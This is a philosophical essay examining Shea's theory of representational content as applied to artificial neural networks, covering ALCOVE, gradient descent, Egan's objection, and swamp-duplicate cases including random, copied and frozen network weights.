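Shea nevertheless says that magnetic bacteria have no representations, which requires the further premise that content would add nothing to an explanation of what the bacteria do. The theory implies that an artificial network has contents if it meets any of the eight conditions. If it meets none of them, a critic who denies that it represents anything must likewise show that citing contents would explain nothing about its behaviour.

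## Whether training gives an object-sorting network a task

The robot that wanders until it happens to recharge learns crudely, from a single success. Most artificial networks learn more methodically, by gradient descent. In his book, Shea works through a small network called ALCOVE, which the psychologist John Kruschke published in 1992 as a model of how people learn categories. It is simple enough that we can ask what each layer represents and whether training gives the network a task.

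### From features to objects to categories

ALCOVE has three layers. Each input node responds to one perceptual feature of an object, such as its brightness or size. Each exemplar node in the second layer responds most strongly to one particular object. The output layer has a node for each category. Shea supposes that there are two categories, A and B, and that somebody trains the network to put A objects into box A and B objects into box B.

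In a simple version of Kruschke's formula, the activation of an exemplar node is e^(−d). To calculate d, take the difference between the presented object and the node's own object on each feature, multiply it by the attention strength for that feature, and add up the results. The activation is 1 when the features match exactly, 0.37 when d is 1, and 0.14 when d is 2. Each category node adds up the activations of the exemplar nodes, each multiplied by an association weight. Training changes the attention strengths and the association weights. For example, if brightness helps to sort the objects and size doesn't, the attention strength for brightness rises.

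Shea writes that training produces the exemplar nodes too. But in Kruschke's original model, the modeller adds these nodes, one for each training object, and the diagram Shea reproduces labels only the attention strengths and association weights as learned.

When the exemplar node for object 1 is active, all of the following become more probable:

- a certain pattern of activity in the input nodes
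- the presence of an object with the visual features of object 1
- the presence of object 1 itself
- the presence of an object with the visual features typical of category A
- the presence of an object that belongs to category A
- the object's ending up in box A

Shea lists these from the strongest correlation to the weakest, with the last two equal. He must be measuring strength by how far the node raises a probability above its usual level, rather than by the resulting probability, because object 1 belongs to category A and so can never be more probable than category A. If there are two objects in each category, all equally common, a perfectly reliable node raises the probability of object 1 from 0.25 to 1, but the probability of category A only from 0.5 to 1.

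### Why the node represents an individual object

Shea concludes that the node represents object 1. He compares whole sets of contents, with one content for each layer. With *object 1* in the middle, the network registers some features, recognizes which object has them, and assigns that object to its category. With *category A* in the middle, the sequence would be features, category, category, so the network would seem to categorize the object twice. That would leave out part of how the network works, because objects 1 and 2 have separate nodes, each with its own link to the output. Shea says only that treating the node as representing a cluster of features would give a less explanatory set of correlations. The output node carries UE information about both the category and the box, so on his theory it concerns both what the object is and where it will go.

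Shea's evidential test, which is based on how success would change if a correlation became stronger or weaker, gives clear results for the input and output layers. The correlation that matters most is with category at the output and with features at the input. Several objects activate the same input node, so strengthening its correlation with one of them would help in some cases and hurt in others.

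Shea finds a tie between two candidate contents for a node in the exemplar layer, the individual object and its category. Suppose that when node 1 is active, the object is object 1 in 90 per cent of cases, object 2 in 4 per cent, and a B object in 6 per cent. The network puts the object in box A each time, so it is right 94 per cent of the time. A perfect correlation with either object 1 or category A would raise this to 100 per cent, because mistaking object 1 for object 2 does not change which box the object goes into.

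The other half of the test, which Shea doesn't discuss for this layer, seems to favour category A over object 1, contrary to Shea's reading. If the node became less selective, so that the figures were 80, 14 and 6 per cent, its correlation with object 1 would be weaker but the network would still be right 94 per cent of the time. Any weakening of its correlation with category A would cause errors. Shea can reply that the test is only evidence and that the structure of the algorithm takes precedence, but then the choice between the two contents depends on which description of the algorithm gives the best explanation.

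Rupert, in a simplified retelling of the case, stresses the training instead. The hidden units already correlated with individual objects while the subject was learning, which led to frequent success, and the resulting reward entrenched the whole procedure. This explains why the procedure lasted, but the explanation would work equally well with *category A* in place of *object 1*.

### Egan's objection

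Frances Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that Shea gets determinate contents only by relying on what theorists find convenient. She accepts that the correlations are objective, but thinks there are too many of them. Flies cause the frog's cell to fire, but so do small, dark, moving things and nutritious flying objects, and in the frog's normal surroundings these are usually the same things. None of the three causal relations is more direct than the others. *Nutritious flying object* seems the obvious choice only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients, and an explanation that mentions nutrition in both the content and the task needs no extra step to connect them. Egan agrees that such explanations are easier to follow, but denies that a naturalistic theory can use our preference for them to settle what a state represents.

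She also thinks the explanation can do without content. One can say that an internal state correlates with a condition in the world, that another correlates with an outcome, and that the processing between them produces the behaviour. Adding that the first state *represents* the condition is a "gloss", a handy way to draw attention to the correlation. Mace and Roskies say in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that Egan's 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, defends the same combination of real vehicles and pragmatic contents. Heemskerk, who defends the explanatory role of content in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, writes there that on Egan's view the gloss is a way of marketing one's research.

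Shea's answer relies partly on the assumption that facts about causal explanation are objective. In his published reply to Egan, he adds that the relevant causes are those of stabilization, not those of the cell's firing. The presence of a fly where the tongue went helped frogs survive, but the fly's black color did not. Similarly, an everyday object's volume may correlate with its mass, but the mass tips the scales. Citing the actual cause also makes an explanation easier to follow, but Shea regards this as a side effect.

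This works well for ALCOVE's output node. The trainer approves of putting an object in box A only if it belongs there. An A object with unusual features still belongs in box A, so the typical features matter only because they usually go with the category.

The exemplar node's content is harder to determine, because an object's being object 1 doesn't in itself earn approval. For states at earlier stages, Shea instead looks for a set of conditions, one for each state, that together make the final condition more probable, in a way that parallels how the internal states cause the final state. This gives some support to his rejection of *category A*, since the network has separate nodes for objects 1 and 2 regardless of what anyone wants to explain. But it doesn't decide between *object 1* and *an object with these features*. Either condition makes category A more probable and fits the order of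 processing, and a new object that looked exactly like object 1 would activate the node just as strongly.

If the network had been trained on views of the same object from several sides and in different lights, and one node had come to respond to all of them, there would be a reason to prefer the individual object as the node's content. But as Shea describes the case, Egan seems to be right that the theorist chooses the content. Shea can concede this without changing his view much, because he already accepts that the robot's target register has no single precise content.

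Egan's claim that content is dispensable is less convincing here. Shea replies that correlations don't determine which outcomes count as successes. If the association weights were altered so that object 3, a B object, went into box A, correlations would explain this result as well as they explain the correct ones. Calling it an error requires mentioning the training. Egan can mention it too, since she accepts the whole cluster of properties Shea describes and objects only to the need for the word "representation". Shea thinks the remaining dispute is about a label, and Egan denies this. But in this case both would cite the same nodes, correlations and training history, and it is hard to find anything further they disagree about.

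### One step of gradient descent

All of this assumes that training gives ALCOVE a task. Shea says it does, because training replaces weight settings that tend to produce incorrect behaviour and stabilizes those that produce correct behaviour. That sounds like trial and error among different settings, whereas gradient descent gradually adjusts a single setting. The relevant clause of his definition requires that producing an outcome has systematically contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it.

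Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its output is σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The output is between 0 and 1, so we can treat it as the probability that the object belongs to category A. The object does belong to A, so the target is 1. The cross-entropy loss is −ln σ(w), and its slope is σ(w) − 1. At w = 0 the output is 0.5 and the slope is −0.5, so a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weight to 0 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The output rises to about 0.62.

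| Steps taken | Weight | Output | Loss | Next change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The network's past outputs contribute to its present disposition, since each change in the weight depends on the output just before it. But the network has never produced exactly the target, and with this formula it never will. If an outcome could become a function only by occurring and being rewarded, producing a 1 would not be one of this network's functions.

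Shea allows for such cases in a note to his definition, where he says that learning also stabilizes an outcome when producing something close to it, along a relevant dimension, accounts for the disposition to produce it. Here the dimension is the probability the network assigns to the right answer, and 0.62 is closer to 1 than 0.5 is.

Shea's treatment of near misses only partly fits training on graded error. Near misses help a learner because they are close to success, but in gradient descent the worst outputs cause the largest changes, and a perfect output would cause none. His account of negative reinforcement fits gradient descent better. A rat in a tank of water learns to find a submerged platform because swimming is unpleasant. Reaching the platform becomes a function of the rat's behaviour, even though the feedback comes from not having reached it.

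The word "stabilized" fits best at the end of training. Once a network's outputs are nearly right, the slope is close to zero and the weights hardly move. If the outputs had been wrong, the next step would have changed the weights. So the network has its present disposition partly because earlier outputs of the same kind were right, which is the sort of explanation the learning clause requires.

In the example, the label determines the direction of every step, and the network's own output affects only the size. But the network still does more than copy the examples it receives, because the loss compares its output with the label, and correction stops when the two agree. Shea denies that a habit someone picks up merely by watching other people comes from feedback, but this doesn't count against the network, because a person who only watches gets no such correction.

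Gradient descent also differs from the learning that Dretske described, in which an inner state already indicates where a peanut is and reward then connects that state to a movement. A network's hidden units typically acquire their useful correlations while the network is learning to use them. Shea's theory allows for this, and he gives artificial networks as the example.

### Whether a score is the right kind of consequence

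A network that outputs the right label gets nothing that could benefit it, unlike an animal that gets food for pressing the right lever. A separate program calculates a number and changes the network's weights.

Shea's conditions on feedback are loose enough to include a score on a label or a person's rating of an answer. People in experiments learn to press F for one image and J for another to earn points that they can later exchange for money. Shea says we can explain this habit without explaining why points reinforce behaviour, and that the learner doesn't have to represent the reinforcer. He also lets "output" cover any kind of effect, although all his own cases involve movement.

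It is less clear which outcome the score stabilizes. Shea counts only outcomes that contribute directly. A match between the network's label and the label in the training data lowers the loss directly. The object's actual category matters only because the labellers usually got it right. Similarly, eating small, dark things helps a frog only because such things are usually food. On a strict reading, the network's task is to give the label that the labellers gave, and its output represents something like *what the labellers call A*.

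A few random mistakes in the labels would make no difference, because Shea excludes accidental reinforcement. But if the labellers consistently mistook huskies for wolves, the network would learn to call huskies wolves, and it would be right to do so if its task comes from its training alone. With accurate labels, nothing in the training separates the task of identifying wolves from the task of matching the labels, and Shea could leave the content indeterminate between them.

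### Trained or designed

Engineers choose a network's data, labels and loss because they want it to do a certain job. This could suggest that the network has its task only by design, in which case its contents would derive from the contents of the engineers' thoughts.

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) himself equates what a network "has been trained to do" with the tasks it "has been designed to perform". His definition doesn't force a choice between training and design, because it requires stabilization *or* design, and a network can have both. The same is true of many laboratory animals. An experimenter who rewards a macaque with juice for looking left intends it to look left, but the macaque's habit gets its function from the juice. A critic could answer that the macaque brings its own liking for juice to the experiment, while the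 network has only the loss that somebody wrote for it. This difference is real, but the learning clause applies wherever the reinforcer comes from.

By Shea's definition, a network can have a task that its designers never intended, and contents that go with that task. Suppose engineers want a network to sort objects by category, but the training data mistakenly labels every bright object A and every dim one B. The trained network sorts by brightness. Sorting by category isn't one of its task functions, because it doesn't do this robustly. Sorting by brightness can be one, because training stabilized it.

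ALCOVE's exemplar nodes may be an exception. Shea recognizes that content can also come from people more directly, as when a programmer intends a database entry to stand for something. If the modeller sets up a node for object 1, the node might represent object 1 in that way, which would explain why this content seems natural. Engineers normally don't assign contents to a deep network's hidden units, so such networks are a better test of the theory.

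### Outside conditions for a network that only emits labels

A task function must also be robust across both inputs and outside conditions. ALCOVE has a range of inputs because objects 1 and 2 have different features and activate different exemplar nodes, but both end up in box A. Small variations in the brightness of object 1 don't add to this range, since they count as one kind of input.

Outside conditions are more of a problem. If someone pushes the robot off course, it corrects its path. Nothing comparable can happen to a network that only emits labels, because once the numbers have reached its input layer, arithmetic determines the label. This may be why Shea adds the boxes, which he says are there to give ALCOVE "a clear task function".

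The boxes don't help much on their own. If a chute carries each object to the box that the output node selects, a jam in the chute can spoil the result, but the network won't correct for it. A better answer is that a condition can be relevant without the system's correcting for it, as in Shea's example of a seed-scattering plant. The plant doesn't detect where the nearest gap in the forest is, but the gap's position counts as a relevant outside condition because it affects where a seedling can grow.

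Lighting, distance, angle of view and background all affect whether an image classifier is likely to be right, and a good classifier gives the right label across many such conditions. These conditions reach the network only through its input, so the two halves of Shea's definition almost coincide, but one half concerns differences in the pixels and the other differences in the scene. On this reading, a classifier has robust outcomes even without boxes or an arm. Many inputs lead to one label, though the network does not have a variety of ways to produce it.

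Robustness doesn't guarantee representation. In his reply to Rupert and two other critics, Shea discusses the pithed frog, whose brain an experimenter has destroyed. The frog can still wipe an irritant off various parts of its body, and can use different limbs to do it. Shea accepts that this looks like a robust outcome, but says that if the frog has only a collection of direct circuits from skin to limb, it achieves robustness without representations. A network that merely paired each kind of input with a label might do the same.

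### Deep image classifiers

This worry is pressing for deep networks, which have many layers, as Shea's 2021 paper describes them. Training gives such a network many dispositions at once, such as labelling one set of images "train" and another "cherry". To a first approximation, how the network should label trains is no guide to how it should label cherries.

Shea calls a computational step content-specific if it is faithful to content only because of the particular contents involved. Someone may be disposed to go straight from *Fido is a dog* to *Fido barks*, for example. That step is good because of what dogs are like, and it gives no guidance about parrots. But the inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" has a form that works for any subject matter. The robot's subtraction of one register from another is also general, because it works at any position on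 the bench. ALCOVE's step from object 1 to category A is content-specific.

Shea's main argument in the paper is that human-like AI needs both kinds of computation. Content-specific networks answer quickly, but they need a lot of data and can lose earlier learning when they learn something new, because the same weights serve every disposition. Some systems therefore have a separate memory that stores past situations individually. They measure a new situation's similarity to each stored one with the same calculation, whatever the situations are. Shea argues that human concepts connect the two kinds of computation, since the same concept can be used in both. He also accepts that networks can learn general operations without a separate memory, and cites evidence that parts of language models track which expressions refer to the same thing.

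Content-specific steps can still form an algorithm with intermediate stages. Shea notes that a deep network as a whole doesn't work like a look-up table, because later layers can use the result of an early step many times. As evidence about the stages, he cites Güçlü and van Gerven's 2015 analysis of a network trained to classify images. Its convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in the image, seem to turn contrast, blobs and edges into contours, shapes and textures, and then into irregular patterns and parts of objects. Different arrangements of edges lead to different shapes. Landau and Keren (2026) describe image classifiers in much the same way. A network with such stages differs from a frog with a separate circuit for each patch of skin.

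The vehicles in such a network are patterns of activation across a whole layer, not single nodes as in ALCOVE. The weights store much of what the network has learned, such as that inputs of a certain kind are likely to be pictures of a dog, but only implicitly, in the transitions from one pattern to the next. Shea counts only the patterns themselves as explicit representations.

A further question is what an edge-detecting pattern represents. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture, and that correlation does not settle which. Shea's theory tends to favour conditions in the outside world. He discusses JIM, a more elaborate relative of ALCOVE with a layer that responds to simple three-dimensional shapes. He takes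 this layer to represent the shapes of objects rather than the regular effects of objects on the system's sensors, because the shapes are what matter to the task.

It is less obvious whether a photograph classifier represents dogs or only pictures of dogs. In training, a label was right or wrong depending on what the picture showed, and no dog had to be present. The content *picture of a dog* therefore explains the network's success more directly than *dog* does. The case for *dog* would be stronger if the network had learned to steer a robot around living dogs.

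Correlations that play no part in the task can also be mistaken for contents. Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more possible spurious correlations between their activations and a given property. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many previously reported similarities between the internal states of different models disappeared, although some more local ones remained. Baker and colleagues distinguish the information that a state carries, or carries in a usable form, from the information that the system uses. Shea's theory requires use, so a layer's correlation with edges has to help explain how the network arrives at the right label. The progression from edges to object parts makes this likely, but the evidence for that progression is about what each layer responds to, and a layer can respond to something that has no effect on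 the label.

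## Swamp duplicates, untrained networks and copied weights

A network produced by training and one produced by chance can have exactly the same weights, and so give the same outputs. If content depends on history, the trained network could represent something while the other represents nothing. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about similar cases involving a person instead of a network.

### Davidson's Swampman

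In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson would. In *What really lives in the swamp?*, a paper about what such thought experiments can teach us, Swampman starts out thinking he was sitting in a seminar room a moment ago, and if someone asks whether he should try philosophy, he considers the pay and the job market and gives a sensible answer.

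On a purely historical account, Swampman's brain states have no functions at this point, so he has no thoughts, and his apparent memory of the seminar room is neither true nor false.

Shea says that on the standard view, a creature without ancestors would have no contents even after a long life of learning. That is true of theories that recognize only evolutionary functions. But Millikan and Dretske hold that some learning can create functions, so Swampman could acquire contents on their theories too.

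Millikan responds to the thought experiment by arguing that scientific kinds group things that are alike for a reason. Human beings are alike because they share ancestors, whereas Swampman resembles them by coincidence, so we can't draw conclusions about his mind from what we know about human minds. Shea finds this incomplete. If Swampman walks off a cliff, he will fall like anyone else, and that will not be a coincidence. Millikan still has to explain why generalizations about content depend on ancestry when generalizations about falling do not.

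Papineau treats the link between content and history as a discovery about the actual world. He concedes that we could explain behaviour in terms of present properties, which would cover Swampman too, but he sees nothing to gain from this because there are no swamp creatures. Shea thinks this concedes too much, because if the two kinds of explanation were equally good, the absence of swamp creatures would not decide between them. He therefore tries to show that explanations which include history are better.

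### An accidental robot and two accidental monkeys

Shea starts with the charger-seeking robot, which here forms by chance when an earthquake strikes an engineer's workshop. At first, there is no right place for the robot to stop. Once it has had time to recharge, the charger is the right place. If noise then upsets its calculations and sends it elsewhere, it has failed, and Shea can explain the failure as a result of misrepresentation.

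Shea next imagines that lightning produces a macaque. When the macaque sees a grape, it grasps and eats it, as an ordinary macaque would. A second swamp macaque always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. According to Shea, neither monkey gets anything right or wrong when it first appears.

The second monkey has no history of successful reaching, so its arm movement does not count as a miss. By contrast, people in an experiment that Shea describes have a long history of reaching successfully. They wear goggles that shift everything they see sideways by 15 degrees. At first they miss the target by nearly that much, and over a series of trials they learn to reach it again. Their early misses are errors because of their history, even though the second monkey may move its arm in the same way.

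After a while the two monkeys differ. Grasping grapes has fed the first monkey and rewarded its way of reaching, so getting grapes has become a function of its behaviour. Reaching to the right has done neither for the second monkey, so its behaviour has not gained a function. Oddly, this means the second monkey can go hungry without its behaviour failing at anything. If it can learn, it will presumably correct its reach, as the people with goggles do, and its behaviour will then have the same function as the first monkey's.

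On this account, a swamp duplicate acquires contents one at a time. A swamp macaque that has eaten grapes but never met a snake may represent where the grapes are without yet representing snakes, even if it would run from one. Acquiring a content need not take long, since Shea allows a single episode of learning to create a function.

Shea uses two more swamp systems to argue against counting whatever a creature does robustly as a success from the start. Catcher reliably catches moving objects that are partly hidden. Misser reliably reaches just outside an object's path, so that the object glances off its hand. If robustness were enough, a catch would be a success for Catcher and a failure for Misser. A small accidental change could also turn Catcher into Misser, and its misses would immediately count as successes. Similarly, a swamp human who always picked a poisonous berry would be behaving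 successfully until the berry killed him. Shea wants a theory that allows for persistent error, as when a guided missile misrepresents its own location and always lands a kilometre too far north.

Shea recognizes that this relies partly on intuition, and that someone could define robust outcomes as successes. He also argues that history explains why a system produces an outcome, while inner states explain how. The first explanation is missing for a new swamp creature. One can still describe how its parts work, but he thinks that talk of content then loses much of its value.

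Shea finds his verdict easier to accept than the standard one partly because the lack of content is brief. He compares it to the way a swamp human would start with no real memories or friends but would soon remember the swamp and get to know the people he met. The verdict also applies only to simple, subpersonal systems. A swamp human's conscious states and thoughts may have content from the beginning, for reasons that varitel semantics does not cover. Shea therefore avoids the most implausible conclusion about Swampman, which is that these states and thoughts have no content at first.

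### Sending Swampman to a laboratory

Even a brief lack of content is awkward. The new macaque's inner states represent nothing when it grasps its first grape but may represent where the grape is when it grasps its second, even though its movements and neural activity could be almost the same both times.

*What really lives in the swamp?* argues from this kind of similarity that representational explanations do not depend on a history of selection. In its thought experiment, Davidson goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither team knows which man it has. Both teams model how their subject remembers and finds his way around, and their models are equally good at predicting behaviour and guiding medical treatment.

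The paper compares this reasoning to experiments in which scientists destroy part of an animal's brain and see whether the animal can still do a task. If it can, and nothing else has taken over, the missing part was not needed. The argument does not assume that Swampman has representations, just as the scientists do not have to assume that the damaged animal is intact. Millikan's point about scientific kinds therefore does not answer it.

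Shea would say that the second laboratory has no success or failure to explain. *What really lives in the swamp?* replies that cognitive scientists explain patterns of behaviour, such as how someone gets from one place to another more often than they would by chance, and that these patterns exist whether or not they count as successes. Rupert raises a similar objection, and Shea accepts part of it in his reply. He suspects that much work in cognitive science doesn't explicitly set out to explain success and failure, but he insists that explaining behaviour is central.

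A laboratory that received the second macaque would notice the difference. A team that did not know the monkey's origin would probably say it was misjudging where grapes are, and might look for brain damage. On Shea's view that diagnosis would be wrong, because the monkey had never had the task of grasping grapes. The two-laboratory argument is therefore more convincing about how inner states guide movement than about which movements are errors.

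The paper also responds to the objection that Swampman soon acquires a history by saying that he could be studied in the laboratory before he does. It adds that if a few minutes of learning are enough for representation, it is unclear why the theory should mention evolution. This second point is weaker. Shea includes evolution because some behaviour, such as a honeybee's dance, owes its function to evolution whether or not the individual has learned anything. He does not require every representation to have an evolutionary past.

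### Functions that depend on the future

Swamp creatures would have functions immediately if functions depended on what an outcome is likely to do for a creature in the future. Grasping grapes would help keep a new macaque alive and reaching to the right of them would not, so a macaque that grasped the grapes would be correct from the first moment, and one that missed them would be mistaken.

Shea's first objection, that there would be far too many functions, applies even to the second monkey. Reaching to the right of a grape would be an excellent habit if someone always put a nut there. To exclude such cases, one has to say which circumstances count, and the obvious choice is those in which the behaviour developed, which would make functions depend on history again.

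Shea's second objection is that a future benefit cannot explain present behaviour. If a future-directed function seems to explain it, he says, this is because outcomes that are likely to be useful have usually been useful in the past.

Paul Griffiths's *In what sense does ‘nothing make sense except in the light of evolution’?* (2009) defends a future-directed account of biological functioning. On this account, a part's functioning is whatever it contributes to an organism's capacity to survive and reproduce, as our best current theory of evolution understands that capacity. Griffiths argues that biologists cannot start from what a part evolved to do. To show that oddly shaped sperm evolved to obstruct the sperm of rival males, they have to show that it did so in ancestral males. If they can show this without knowing what the sperm had evolved to do in those ancestors, they can study living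 males in the same way. Otherwise, they have to look at still earlier ancestors, and so on without end.

Griffiths also rejects accounts that define functions by what keeps an individual alive, because survival and reproduction can conflict. Males of *Antechinus*, a small Australian marsupial, have a frenzied mating season, after which their immune systems collapse and they all die. The mouthparts of adult mayflies never fully develop, which doesn't help the adult survive but makes sense as part of how mayflies reproduce. Shea's theory can accommodate such cases because it treats persistence as only one source of functions. A representation that leads a male spider to a mate who will eat him can get its content from his ancestors' reproduction, while representations that keep his body stable can get theirs from his own survival.

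Shea rejects the positive proposal for the same two reasons as before, and adds that it is unclear how many generations ahead one should look when measuring reproductive success. Griffiths partly answers the problem of choosing the circumstances by pointing out that biologists can explain why cane toads do so well in Australia, where they did not evolve, without first working out which environment is historically normal for them. This works for an established population in a known place, but it gives less guidance about a lone monkey that has just appeared in a swamp.

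Griffiths's regress argument concerns where biologists must begin their research, and Griffiths agrees that they can go on to discover what a trait evolved to do. The argument doesn't refute Shea's definition, which requires only that a past outcome had certain effects, not that it was a function at the time. Shea's second objection matters little to Griffiths's project of saying what biologists should study, but it matters once someone uses future-directed functions to explain behaviour through content.

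*Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* gives a different account of functions without a history, defining a trait's function as what selection or learning is pushing it to do now. If height on a landscape stands for fitness, selection tends to push organisms uphill and keep them on the peaks, and what they do at a peak gives the function of similar traits nearby. Shea considers treating stabilization as a present force but decides against it because, he says, a force that holds an object in place acts all the time, while a disposition that an animal could exercise does not.

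### Whether survival favours one behaviour over another

Critics of persistence make a more specific objection than Griffiths does. They build on Shea's own remark that a bacterium escaping a poison keeps all its dispositions, not just the one that saved it. In *E. coli*, the disposition that saves it is to tumble in a random new direction when the concentration of a harmful chemical rises.

The thesis *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions* argues that persistence cannot set a standard of success. It holds that a process can set one only if it favours some outcomes over the alternatives because of their consequences. Natural selection and learning do this, but mere survival preserves good and bad habits alike.

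Survival would still not turn every habit into a function. Suppose the bacterium also makes some useless movement. Both behaviours survive, but only tumbling helped to keep the bacterium alive, and Shea's definition requires such a contribution. But survival cannot replace a worse behaviour with a better one in the same individual. The disagreement is over whether a standard of success requires such replacement. Shea thinks it is enough that tumbling has kept the bacterium alive and so partly explains why we find a bacterium that tumbles. He adds that survival can favour a behaviour indirectly, by giving an animal time to learn to do it better.

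Shea's replies to his reviewers, published in 2020 and 2021, predate the thesis and deal mainly with other problems. He could drop persistence with little effect on the swamp macaques, because they learn. A swamp bacterium that could not learn would then have no functions however long it lived, and only its descendants could acquire them through selection.

### Whether the two parts of the theory work together

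Sánchez accepts the components of Shea's theory but argues that they don't combine. He says that if content depends on both history and present relations, neither should be enough alone, and each should determine something that the other doesn't. He thinks swamp systems fail this test. Suppose an inner state of a swamp creature correlates both with apples and with red spherical objects. Rewarding the creature for its catches makes it a catcher of *apples or red spherical objects*, so the reward doesn't determine which of the two the state represents.

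Shea can reply that the reward does determine the content. A red rubber ball provides no food, so the fact that the caught objects were apples helps to explain why the habit lasted, while their colour and shape do not. Sánchez anticipates this kind of answer and objects that if history can determine the content, then history alone determines it and the correlations are superfluous.

But in a system with several parts, history alone does not determine what each part represents. The robot's history establishes that its task is to reach the charger. Which register represents the robot's position and which represents the charger's depends on what each register correlates with and how the robot uses it. Sánchez deliberately concentrates on which contents there are and says little about which internal states carry them, so he misses correlation's largest contribution.

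Sánchez's objection is stronger for the brain system that people use to judge how many things there are. In Shea's example, people see a group of objects and press a button that many times, or hear a series of tones and move a slider. Shea thinks the system represents number in general, rather than the number of objects in one case and the number of tones in the other. Sánchez objects that we can describe both activities as one task, reporting a number, only if we have already decided what the system represents. Shea's evidence is that the same specialized brain area is active in both, which is a fact about mechanism, not history. This is a problem if history and correlation must always contribute in the same way, as Sánchez assumes. Shea's theory doesn't need that assumption, but without it the theory gives no simple rule for how much each contributes.

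Sánchez raises a similar objection about what content explains. On a weak reading of robustness, every behaviour that natural selection has favoured is robust, so robustness adds nothing beyond a history of selection. On a strong reading, a system needs more than one way of detecting the same condition, so the plant that responds only to temperature would qualify if it also responded to light. Sánchez argues that, on the strong reading, we can tell that a system deserves an explanation in terms of content from how it works, without appealing to its history.

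According to Sánchez, Shea told him in personal communication that robustness and stabilization are different things that laws of nature tend to bring together. Sánchez replies that even if they always occurred together, we might need only one of them to decide whether a system's behaviour calls for content. Shea also told him that robustness comes in degrees, and Sánchez replies that Shea needs a way to tell when it is present at all.

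The case of Catcher and Misser is a better reply to the strong reading. The two may have the same sensors, the same number of routes from input to movement, and equally robust behaviour. We can learn what each tends to do by examining how it works, but not whether a dropped object is a mistake. If content has to explain mistakes, a system's history still adds something to the explanation. If content only has to explain how a system manages to do what it does, Sánchez's argument and the argument from the two laboratories are much harder to reject.

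### A network that was right by luck

These cases are less fanciful for artificial networks, because people can draw weights at random, copy them exactly and freeze them. Landau and Keren extend Shea's answer about Swampman to large language models, arguing that functions can come from learning, design and stabilization as well as from evolution. Neither they nor Shea, in his sections on swamp systems, discuss random, copied or frozen weights, so the verdicts on these three cases are inferences from Shea's definitions.

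Suppose a network with random weights has to sort ten objects into two categories, and is as likely to be right as wrong about each one, independently of the others. The chance that it sorts all ten correctly is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. With a thousand such networks, the chance that at least one sorts all ten correctly is better than even.

Even if the lucky network does this robustly, nothing has stabilized the outcome and nobody designed the network to produce it. It therefore has no task function and, on Shea's theory, no contents. An equally improbable network that gets all ten objects wrong also has no task function, so it isn't making mistakes. The two networks are like Catcher and Misser.

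This changes if an engineer picks out the lucky network and uses it to sort objects. Shea mentions that people can give a system a function by co-opting it as well as by designing it. Sorting would then be a task function of the network, though it would depend on the engineer's intentions.

A program could also pick the weights. A machine running it would draw random weights, test them, and draw again until all ten answers were right. It would closely resemble the robot whose target register changes at random until a recharge fixes its value, which Shea counts as a case of learning. The machine as a whole would have the task of sorting, without an engineer having to notice which weights worked. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In that respect, the machine resembles natural selection more than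 gradient descent does.

Suppose ordinary training starts from weights that happen to give nearly perfect answers already. The corrections are tiny, so the network barely changes. But, like any trained network, it now keeps its disposition partly because its answers were right. On this reading of Shea's learning clause, it has gained a function, and possibly contents, with almost no internal change. The macaque's first and second grapes raise the same difficulty.

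### Copied weights

Exact copies of trained networks matter more in practice, because companies run the same trained weights on many machines at once. If the copies had no content, few of the networks that people use would represent anything. But Shea describes the relevant learning as learning "within an individual system", and a machine that has just received a file of weights has not yet learned anything.

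The simplest answer is that a network is the same system wherever it runs. If engineers moved a half-trained network to another computer, we wouldn't say it had lost what it learned. The copy's dispositions depend on the earlier training just as the original's do. Shea's definition permits this answer but doesn't specify how to count networks.

Copies might also inherit functions as members of a lineage. Shea lets his definitions apply to lineages as well as individuals, and his evolutionary clause covers behaviour that people pass on culturally. A habit that someone learns only by watching others can have a function if it spread through her group because of its effects. Likewise, if people copy the networks that sort well and delete the others, sorting well helps to explain why the copies exist. This would not cover a backup if someone backs up every network regardless of performance. To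 have a function, that backup would have to qualify under the first answer or have a user who intends it to do the job.

A duplicate that arose by chance would be different, because by Shea's definitions it would have no contents when run. It would be the network equivalent of Swampman. Its file would be identical to the trained network's, so inspecting the two files would not show which one came from training. Even if a network has only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the probability that random bits will match them all is 1 in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁸¹⁶.

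### Frozen weights

A network keeps its functions after its weights stop changing, because Shea's definition requires that an outcome *has been* stabilized and sets no limit on how long ago. Shea says that robust behaviour and stabilization establish a task function "at the time of stabilization", and that a system can have a task function it is no longer able to perform.

Similar cases occur in people. Some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement, can still correct a reach while their arm is moving but do not adapt to goggles that shift what they see. Shea cites these patients to separate the control of a movement from the learning that tunes it. It would be strange to say that their reaching had lost its purpose because it could no longer improve.

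A trained network with frozen weights can't correct itself or gain a new function through learning. If someone corrupts its weights so that it reliably swaps the two categories, it will fail at its old task until someone repairs it. If its users give it a new job that it happens to do well, its success doesn't change its weights, so any new function would have to come from the users' intentions.

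Frozen weights are awkward for the alternative in *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, on which functions depend on present pressures. When training stops, nothing pushes the weights in any direction. If a function requires an active push, the network loses its functions whenever engineers stop training and regains them when they restart it. If the shape of the loss landscape is enough, the frozen network keeps its functions, and a lucky untrained network could have them too. But the same weights can score well on many measures of loss, so one would have to say which measure defines the landscape when none is in use.

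## Whether a model trained on Othello moves represents the board

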